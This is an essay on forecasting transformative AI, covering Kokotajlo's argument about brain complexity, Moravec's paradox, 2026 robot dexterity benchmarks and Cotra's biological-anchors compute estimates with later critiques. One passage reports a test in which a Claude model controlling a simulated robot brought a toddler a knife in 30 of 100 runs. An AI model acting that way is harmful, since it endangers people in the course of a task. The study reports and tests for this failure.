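Intelligence might look harder to build than it is because of properties of the brain such as its low energy use, its many kinds of cell or its ability to reassign tissue after an injury. *Why Brains Beat AI*, a blog post responding to Kokotajlo's later forecasts, says that brains are still ahead of AI in complexity, plasticity and social learning, and gives this as a reason to expect slower progress.

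Kokotajlo uses flight as a test case. In the 1890s a sceptic could have pointed out that birds flap, regrow their feathers and soar for long distances in ways nobody could explain. All of this mattered to birds, but the first aeroplanes needed none of it.

One argument is that evolution would have produced an intricate brain even if a simple network ten times as large could do the same things. A brain ten times the size would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth harder. Animals with longer childhoods could learn more, but they would also be vulnerable to predators for longer, so being born with some instincts is an advantage. Evolution already tests variations in millions of animals, so finding clever refinements takes few extra resources. Much of the brain's built-in structure may also exist to make animals pursue survival and reproduction, and have little to do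 with how capable they are.

If he is right, the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence about how hard AI is to build, because the brain would be intricate whether AI was hard to build or easy. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to need only a large, simple network or to need most of the brain's special features. If the brain would have a 95% chance of looking intricate in the first case and would certainly look intricate in the second, then seeing that it is intricate lowers the probability that a simple network is enough from 50% to 0.95/1.95, or about 49%. The forecaster has also gained no reason to think that a simple network would work.

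A sceptic could argue that a long list of missing properties matters because only one of them has to be a real obstacle. If ten independent properties each had a 10% chance of causing a long delay, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But the sceptic has to justify the 10%, because people could also have listed ten mysterious properties of birds in 1895, eight years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

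### Two conditions for a better argument

Kokotajlo says the sceptic can repair the argument by defending two further claims: that transformative AI probably needs the property, and that people are unlikely to find it fairly soon after they can train a network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime. He expects developers to find many missing properties quickly at that point, because they can use computers to search for designs, make the problem easier with still larger networks, and borrow ideas from biology.

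Flight provides a counterexample to each claim. Aeroplanes did not need a bird's energy efficiency, and the Wrights took only a few years to work out the control that aeroplanes did need. The second example supports Kokotajlo's argument less if a forecaster wants to predict the decade in which machine intelligence will arrive.

Fusion shows that the repaired argument can succeed. A sceptic in 1955 could have correctly argued that a fusion power station must stop its hot fuel from losing heat too quickly, and that this would take far longer than two decades to achieve.

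### Learning from little data

Kokotajlo examines one property in detail, the ability to learn from few examples. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much language.

The weak form of the argument is that AI is not near because it learns much more slowly than people do, and a person who learned so slowly would be severely disabled. Kokotajlo replies that aeroplanes work well even though a bird as wasteful as an aeroplane would soon die.

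The stronger form of the argument depends on AI needing to learn from few examples. Companies have plenty of data on call-centre work and driving, but automating those jobs would not transform the world. There are far fewer examples of managing a corporation or designing a new kind of chip. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes at such work, and its skills might be obsolete by the time it had enough experience.

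He also has to show that the property will take a long time to find. Researchers had tried for decades without success. Larger networks learn from fewer examples, but on the trend he imagines, networks several orders of magnitude larger would still need more examples than people do. A computer search for a better learning method might take many generations, as evolution's search did.

Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but does not accept it. He made up some of its claims because they sounded plausible, without checking them, and others seemed false to him.

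In 2021, the year of his essay, a program called EfficientZero learned to play a set of Atari games from about two hours of play per game, and scored higher on average than human testers. Atari games are much simpler than running a company, but the result makes the estimate of "decades at least" look less certain.

AI may not need to learn from little data at every stage. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave each model five practice attempts at a task, let it keep only the notes and code it had written, and then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It could make use of so little practice because it had already trained on an enormous amount of other material, and developers pay for that training only once, however many copies they run.

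The objection is still serious for physical skills, where there is nothing comparable to internet text. The company Physical Intelligence needed about eight hours of data to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, which an adult can learn by watching someone do it once. Broader training seems to help here too. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robot maker Figure tested a robot on household tasks in homes it had never entered. The robot completed 9% of whole tasks when Figure trained its network from scratch, and 56% when the network had first trained on a large collection of human behaviour. Figure reported these numbers itself, and nobody has independently reviewed them.

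### Skills that feel effortless

People underestimate how hard a natural capability is to build when they judge it by how hard it feels. They have no access to most of what their brains do. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying, "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." A task that feels effortless can therefore need a lot of computation and be difficult for a machine.

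Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that evolution has refined animals' senses and movement for about a billion years, so the brain handles them superbly and without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in his view people find it hard only because they are not yet good at it.

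Mitchell gives examples of researchers who made the false assumption. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than the tenth of a second needed to recognise your mother. Mitchell argues that recognising your mother is itself an extraordinary feat. In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person under a second, either now or in the near future.

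The best-known test case is a 1966 summer project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Papert (1966) sent the group the plan, *The Summer Vision Project*, on 7 July. The plan was to use the summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system", with the work divided among about a dozen people. This was more modest than the popular version of the story, in which professors asked students to solve computer vision over the summer.

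By the end of July the programs were to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with evenly coloured faces, set against a plain background. In August the group would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was a system that named objects by matching them with a stored list.

Papert's timetable underestimated the difficulty of vision, even though he did not expect to solve all of it. He allowed a few weeks to get from plain bricks to cups and tools on untidy backgrounds, a difference in difficulty that a toddler would not notice. Three years later, Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) still described work on computer vision in detail. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, by AI as Normal Technology, dates the great improvement in recognising everyday objects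 to around 2012, some 46 years after Papert's memo.

### Early success as a first step

Progress on an easy part of a problem can also make the rest look close. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the *first-step fallacy*, a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI lies at the end of a continuous path, so that any improvement in a program, however small, counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

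Langley made a similar mistake when he enlarged his successful models to carry a man. The models' flights had not tested the stronger frame and better control that a full-sized machine needed. The Wrights, by contrast, used each of their gliders to test the control system they would later use in their powered airplane.

Mitchell lists machines that people had described as first steps, including the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Watson supports her warning, because it did very well in a narrow demonstration and then failed in many practical uses. GPT-3 now looks like a weaker example, because developers enlarged and refined the same kind of network to make the models that can write code and control robots in 2026. That doesn't show that this approach will reach human-level AI, but a critic in 2021 who dismissed GPT-3 as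 a false first step would have badly underestimated what came next.

The analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon works because everyone knows that no tree is tall enough. With AI, nobody can see where a method will stop working, so the critic has to name an obstacle and explain why the method won't overcome it. Dreyfus named common sense, but his critics thought he misjudged other obstacles. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer could not reasonably be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm built by Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against people, although it lost to all the advanced players. Dreyfus was wrong about what computers could do, but the robot came more than fifty years after Papert's paper, so anyone who took the mockery to mean that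 such a robot was close would also have been wrong.

### Vision, language and dexterity in 2026

In 2021 Mitchell listed things that people do without much thought but that had proved among the hardest for machines, such as making sense of a scene, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. Five years later, machines had made very uneven progress on these tasks.

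Conversation has changed the most. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) described six everyday situations in text to five of Anthropic's Claude models, which nearly always responded helpfully and safely.

The same team then had the models control a simulated robot in the same situations, and the models often misread their surroundings. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the tests to bring out failures, so these are not the rates to expect in a real home. Still, the results suggest that recognising objects in photographs, which Papert hoped to do in 1966, is much easier than following events in a room while acting in it.

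Robots now move very well over open ground. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a competition in Beijing, faster than any person has run it. A year earlier, the fastest robot had taken more than 20 seconds. In the Artificial Analysis test, every model walked its simulated robot to the goal without moving a package, though a separate controller kept the robot balanced.

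The nine models did much worse with the robot's hands. GPT-6.2 Astra played the toy piano and worked the abacus perfectly. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got only five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

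Other tests of dexterity gave similar results. In *HandsOn* (2026), GPT-6 succeeded in 29 of 660 trials, or 4.4%, although 260 trials ended because the model reached its call limit. In *Evo-DexBench* (2026), the best of six programs built for robots succeeded 24.4% of the time across 30 tasks.

Real robots do better on tasks their developers train them for. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, such as opening a door or making a peanut butter sandwich. Within three and a half months, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. According to Understanding AI, its robot succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. In January 2026 Holson published harder challenges, including hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI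 had found no announced solution to any of them.

Running is easier for a robot than folding laundry, partly because a running robot touches only the ground. One robotics executive told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything". A robot that handles objects has to predict how each one will respond, because a towel changes shape in the hand and a full glass behaves differently from a bag of crisps.

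Some of the remaining difficulty has little to do with intelligence. Physical Intelligence's robot had a gripper too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the company did not attempt to have it turn a shirt the right way out. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it send several commands without a new model response for each one, it succeeded in all 10, typically in 4 minutes. The model was the same in both cases, so a forecaster who blamed the first result on the model would have overestimated how much it needed to improve.

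### Is Moravec's paradox a law?

Many people now treat Moravec's paradox as a general rule that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. AI as Normal Technology points out that nobody has tested this rule. A test would need a fair sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines.

Researchers mostly talk about tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or measuring the brightness of an image, because programmers solve them and move on. They also say little about tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, because there is little progress to report.

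To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that people and computers both find 400 of 1,000 tasks easy and another 400 hard, while 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for computers. Across all the tasks, difficulty for people and difficulty for computers have a correlation of 0.6. If researchers discuss only the 200 tasks on which the two differ, the correlation is −1, and the paradox appears to hold without exception.

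*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* similarly argues that people remember the surprising cases, and suggests that the true correlation between how hard tasks are for people and for computers is close to zero. Nobody knows the real figure, since it depends on which tasks are sampled. A commenter doubts that one figure could mean much, because tasks may differ on several scales, such as visual recognition and handling symbols, and everything people find possible may cover only a narrow band of each. Nearly all tasks would then be either trivial or hopeless for a computer at any given time.

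Moravec's own claim was narrower than the popular rule, and it described the computers of the 1980s well. Another commenter on the post defends it, arguing that machines still lagged behind people at understanding images. It has predicted later progress less well. People used to cite vision as a standard example of a skill that was hard for machines, but they stopped after neural networks improved quickly around 2012. They have since stopped citing running too. Neither walking nor picking up a dish takes an adult much thought, yet robots now walk well and pick up dishes badly, so ease for people does not explain the difference.

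AI as Normal Technology also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs that planned how to stack blocks, and these worked only in small worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about ordinary life needs common sense, which people find easy and early programs lacked. Abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that machines can learn without common sense.

The availability of feedback may be a better guide to what will be hard for machines. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. Feedback may also help explain why running has been easier for robots than handling cloth, since a simulator can easily detect whether a runner has fallen, while realistic cloth is much harder to simulate. This is only a rough guide, but forecasters can check what feedback is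 available before a breakthrough happens.

### Short descriptions and long searches

The small size of a design can also make a capability look easier to build than it is. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each of which takes two bits to store because there are four possible letters. The whole genome therefore fits into about 775 megabytes, less than many video games, and only part of it concerns the brain. Someone might conclude from this that the plan for a general intelligence is short, and so cannot be very hard to find.

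Even a short solution can be hard to find, and the difficulty depends mainly on whether the searcher can tell when part of it is right. Someone guessing a 12-digit lock code at random has a trillion possibilities to try. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the same person can find each digit in at most ten tries and the whole code in at most 120.

The bacterial genome that the Venter Institute copied would fit into about 275 kilobytes, less than most phone photos. Biologists can read every letter of it but still cannot design a cell from scratch.

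In *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* (2025), Malmesbury suggests that people fail to design some living mechanisms because the mechanisms are too simple. The essay's example is the butterfly, which many would assume is more complicated than a nuclear reactor or a microchip because people can build those but not a butterfly. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, with its 37 logic gates, also fits Malmesbury's description. An engineer would normally use more parts and give each a separate job so that she could test them one at a time, which would make the design longer to write down but much easier to find.

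A genome is an incomplete description of an animal. It works only inside a cell that can already read it, and it does not contain what the animal learns during its life. A forecaster who compares the genome with the billions of numbers in a trained network is comparing a plan for a learner with the result of learning. The genome's closer counterpart is the much shorter program that sets up and trains the network.

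A long description can be easy to find when there is good feedback. Gradient descent, for example, finds the billions of numbers in a trained network in a few months. Researchers have no comparable signal for improving the training program itself, so they mostly have to try an idea and see how well the trained network does.

Kokotajlo says his largest uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is how much "special sauce" it needs beyond size and training time. He quotes another writer who asks a similar question, whether a network that starts with very little built-in information can learn the rest. If it can, the missing program is short, but finding it could still take a long time. For example, a programmer can now write a working transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, in a few hundred lines of code, but researchers published the design only in 2017,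 about sixty years after the first artificial neural networks.

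## Turning brains and evolution into estimates of computing needs

Forecasters who can't tell how hard it will be to find a design for human-level AI can still ask how much computation it will take to train. Several people have estimated this using a *biological anchor*, a quantity taken from brains or evolution. The anchors in common use range from the computation one human brain performs while a person grows up to the computation of every nervous system in the history of evolution, which is about seventeen orders of magnitude larger.

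### Early estimates from the brain

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing noted that estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favoured the low end. He thought 10⁹ digits would be enough for a machine to pass as human about 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation, and he expected this in about fifty years. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could have filled that memory in fifty years, but he suggested building a machine that learned like a child instead.

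In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec switched to processing speed. He began with the retina because programmers already knew how to detect edges and movement in images. The retina handles about a million points ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each point, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's circuitry, so Moravec multiplied by that ratio and got roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the brain. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

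Hardware reached Moravec's figure roughly when he had predicted. Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 had a peak speed of slightly more than 10¹⁴ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, and later chips were faster. Human-level AI did not arrive with them. According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the debate over such forecasts, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Moravec went wrong because he ignored training. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, which is much less than the amount needed to produce one.

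### From the brain's speed to a training run

Cotra's 2020 report made training the centre of the calculation. She worked in four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP/s the brain performs.
2. Adjust for how far current designs trail the brain.
3. Work out how much computation it would take to train a system of that size with 2020 methods.
4. Project when a developer could afford that much.

Cotra based her estimate of the brain's computing speed on work by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. His main method is to count signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, which makes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to imitate each signal, it would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match the brain. Cotra used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central estimate, then multiplied it by ten because she expected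 artificial designs to be less efficient.

That adjustment rested partly on her adviser's comparisons of human-made devices with natural ones. In Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), the commenter David Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. He quotes a gap of about 2.5 orders of magnitude, although Cotra's training estimates used a central figure of only one order of magnitude. Cotra did check her framework by comparing AI models with animals. It implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought consistent with what they could do.

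For most of her anchors, the third step uses this formula:

Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the computation the system performs per second of experience. *D* is the number of examples, or data points, it has to learn from. *H*, the *effective horizon length*, is how many seconds of experience each data point takes. *H* depends on how long it takes to see whether a change has made the system better or worse, which can be within a second for predicting the next word but may be years for managing a company.

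To estimate *D*, Cotra needed the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Existing networks performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input. She thought a system would have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second to match the pace of human speech and reactions. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, so a network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses. From experiments on much smaller networks, she took the number of data points to grow with the number of parameters raised to the power of about 0.8.

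Suppose the network needs 10¹⁴ data points, about one for every three parameters. With a horizon of 32 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 10¹⁴ data points, or about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. With a horizon of a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, it takes about 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP, a million times as much.

Cotra called the horizon her largest uncertainty. The length of a task does not determine the horizon, because a system may learn most of what it needs from shorter stretches. A game of Dota, a team battle game, takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played it well with a horizon of about two minutes, making up for mediocre strategy with very fast tactics. When a task needs both quick and slow skills, the average depends heavily on the mixture. If 80% of the data points take one second, 80% of the rest take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, the average is about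 15 minutes. If the share is 20% instead of 80%, the average is more than four years.

### Six anchors and their weights

Because she could not settle the horizon, Cotra divided it into three ranges and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three more that start from other biological quantities. These are the values and weights in her report:

| Anchor | Starting point | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
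|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷, raised to 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, with data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, with data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's speed, with data points of up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
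| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Some later accounts misstate these figures. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. Alexander's later writing gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵.

The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched among short genomes, each of which builds a large brain, rather than among all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could do the same. A network with 750 million parameters running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would use each parameter millions of times a second, which no successful design does. She also found some evidence against the idea. If it were right, training a network to learn new video games as well as a person should have cost about $2.25 million in 2020,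 but nobody had produced one. She kept the anchor mainly as a rough guide to how many long-horizon data points an ordinary network might need.

The weights are Cotra's judgements. She gave an 80% probability that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone might say one in three. She gave a 10% probability that all six anchors were too low, and thought 25% was defensible. If we add up her weights starting from the anchor that needs the least compute, the total passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so her central estimate was around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP.

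### Passing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the only one that AI developers have clearly passed in raw computation. Cotra assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

By Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, GPT-4 took 20 times a brain's lifetime of computation and Grok 4 took about 500 times. Neither model could match people across nearly all cognitive work, so a brain's lifetime of computation is not enough by itself. This conclusion does not depend much on the estimate of the brain's speed. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 still took five times that. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

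This is evidence against the view that artificial networks learn as efficiently as children, which Cotra did not hold. She set the median for this hypothesis at a thousand times the raw figure, partly because existing systems needed so much more experience than people. A person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read the text used to train GPT-3. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with expectations about faces, objects and language that a network has to learn.

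She then raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP because no company had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If slightly more computation were enough for transformative AI, someone would probably have paid for it already. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's.

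Cotra's medians assume 2020 methods, so a fair test has to allow for better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 were equivalent to 5 × 10²⁶ × 3⁵, or about 10²⁹, FLOP in 2020. That is ten times the adjusted median, but Grok 4 did not have an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. More than half of the probability Cotra assigned under this anchor is therefore now hard to defend.

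Jacob Cannell proposed a rival model in *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power* (2022) that relies much more on the lifetime figure. He thinks the abilities of animals and artificial networks both depend mainly on how much computation goes into their learning, roughly the size of the network times how long it trains. He regards the brain as a general learning machine close to the physical limits of efficiency, so he sees no need to count evolution's search. His model implies that human-level AI should come much sooner than Cotra expected.

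Cannell's model has the advantage of using one quantity for animals and machines, and it fits the rapid improvement of language models since 2022 better than the long-horizon or evolution anchors do. But if equal computation gave equal ability, GPT-4 should have matched an adult human, and it did not. This may be because GPT-4's computation went into text, with little practice at acting. If so, total computation doesn't predict ability without further facts about the training.

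### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom had already estimated in 2012 what it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They assumed that evolution needed a billion years and that about 10²⁵ neurons exist in the world at any time, about a tenth of them in insects. To finish within one year, a computer would have to run a billion times as fast as nature, which is equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed.

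The rest depends on how detailed the model of each neuron must be. A very detailed model takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, the top of their range. The simplest models of single neurons take about 1,000 FLOP/s each, which gives 10³⁷. They also allowed for coarser models that treat neurons in groups and need 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Those would bring the total as low as about 10³⁴, so their published lower end of 10³¹ appears to be a thousand times lower than their assumptions imply.

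Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates for a computer that runs for a year, whereas Cotra's evolution anchor is a total. She multiplied three numbers:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The average animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes vastly outnumber animals with large brains. Multiplying the 2012 rates by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year makes the two estimates comparable. The published range becomes 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, and Cotra's total falls near the bottom of it. Correcting the lower end raises it to 3 × 10⁴¹, slightly above her total.

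Both estimates count only nervous systems and leave out the cost of simulating the world the animals lived in. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected attempts to price this:

| Critic | What the estimate covers | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nuño Sempere | A simplified environment, added to Cotra's total | still about 10⁴¹ |
| Ege Erdil | All of the Earth, using the energy it receives from the Sun | 10⁴⁵ |
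| The blogger meanderingmoose | All of the Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |

The results differ so much because the critics estimated the computing needs of different things. Sempere's environment needs about 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹. Testing whether a worm can find food doesn't require simulating every molecule. Jennifer Lin, another critic, thought the environment might take a large share of the total but gave no number. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up. They also noticed that an answer would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which is to use what evolution actually took rather than a guess about what it might have taken.

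Like Erdil, they preferred to start from sunlight, but they assumed that living things compute no more efficiently than a human brain. That gave them upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, below Cotra's estimate. However, their method should give more than 10⁴⁷ FLOP, because the Earth receives about 5 × 10³³ joules of sunlight over a billion years, and a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Their figures are therefore not a reliable reason to lower the anchor.

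Engineers could probably use much less computation than evolution did, and not only by selecting directly for the skill they want. Cotra points out that the number of animals depended on the food supply, and nothing kept it small enough for an efficient search. AlphaStar gives some idea of how much less computation engineers might need. It learned to play a complicated game, and its whole training used as much computation as she attributes to a hundredth of a second of evolution.

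She nevertheless left the anchor at 10⁴¹. She had spent less time on it than on the others, and used the reductions to offset computation she might have missed, such as computation for the chemistry inside early animals. She called this "an easy fudge". Critics worry most that the estimate omits the computation on planets where intelligence never evolved. Erdil thought that allowing for this selection effect could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, a limit that depends on assumptions about how rare intelligence is. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wanted to cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolution is such an inefficient way to search.

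### From a requirement to a date

Cotra's last step was to project how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend. Together, these trends determine the growth of *effective computation*, the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. In her report, Cotra's median estimate for when developers could afford the computation for transformative AI was 2052.

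Cotra had spent the least time on algorithms. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to recognise photographs as well as the network AlexNet had in 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate of about 1.3 a year, because researchers could aim at a photograph test, but nobody can yet measure progress towards transformative AI directly. Transformative AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that readers might reasonably adjust Hernandez and Brown's rate upwards instead.

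She also expected algorithms to reduce the total computing requirement for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors by no more than a factor of about 100 by 2100. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would reach that limit in a little over four years.

### Two objections

Yudkowsky rejected the method itself because, as Alexander describes his view in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he did not trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Similarly, a forecaster in 1900 could not have predicted the aeroplanes of 1920 by measuring how an existing machine was improving. Yudkowsky also expected AI well before the 2050s. If existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would have decades to find better ones, so AI could come early with either existing or new methods.

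When Yudkowsky did suggest an anchor, he put the computation needed for training somewhere between that of a human childhood and that of evolution. Alexander explains the reasoning in his earlier review: evolution finds good designs by blind chance, while a child learns with a mind already built to get the most from its experience, so engineers should need an amount between the two. However, Cotra's figures for these bounds are 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range far too wide to give a date.

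Alexander replied in 2026 that no new approach had replaced neural networks trained on ever more computation. He mentions that in 2024 developers began having models use much more computation on each answer, but he thinks this change is too small to count as a new approach. That is debatable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much training computation as GPT-4, yet it was much more capable, so a good part of the gain came from something other than larger training runs. Whether to call that algorithmic progress or a new approach is partly a question of definition, but Cotra's formula has no term for the computation used on each answer.

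The blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that the elaborate model largely restated one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. If that continues for long enough, developers can afford any computation, including a rerun of evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model was still useful because it calculated when each requirement would become affordable.

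Nostalgebraist's wider point has held up better. He argued that a model with many parts can depend almost entirely on one or two of them, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones. As a secondary example, he mentioned that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classification.

### What the forecast got wrong

In his February 2026 retrospective, Alexander agrees that this was the main error. He draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model. Davidson extended the model to allow for AI systems speeding up AI research.

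By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but they did not account for developers making training runs longer. They also greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to improve by a factor of 1.3 a year when it improved by a factor of about 3. Alexander attributes the low estimate to the use of photograph recognition, which had become an easy task, so progress looked slow because researchers had already found most of the savings. Together, these errors led Cotra and Davidson to forecast that effective computation would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it grew by a factor of 10.7.

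Alexander also uses 3.6 for the actual yearly growth in physical computation, and multiplies it by 3.0 for algorithmic progress to get his total. Crox's own totals differ, at about 12 times a year for actual growth and about 2.5 for Davidson's original settings. If Alexander's forecast figure is right, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude.

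GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so Cotra's central estimate was roughly twelve orders of magnitude away in 2020. The time needed to cross that gap is 12 divided by the logarithm, to base ten, of the yearly growth:

| Source of the figure | Growth a year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, from Alexander | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Actual, from Alexander | 10.7 times | 12 |
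| Forecast, from Crox | 2.5 times | 30 |
| Actual, from Crox | 12 times | 11 |

The date moves from about 2042 to about 2032 using Alexander's figures. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she did not expect growth to stay constant. She had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds up the computation saved by known improvements to the design of language models and finds surprisingly little. It roughly estimates that using only part of a network for each input saves perhaps a factor of 3, five other well-known changes together save less than 1.5, and the remaining tricks of this kind might save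 2, which makes about ninefold in total over several years. Other gains, such as handling longer texts, are harder to express as savings on a fixed task.

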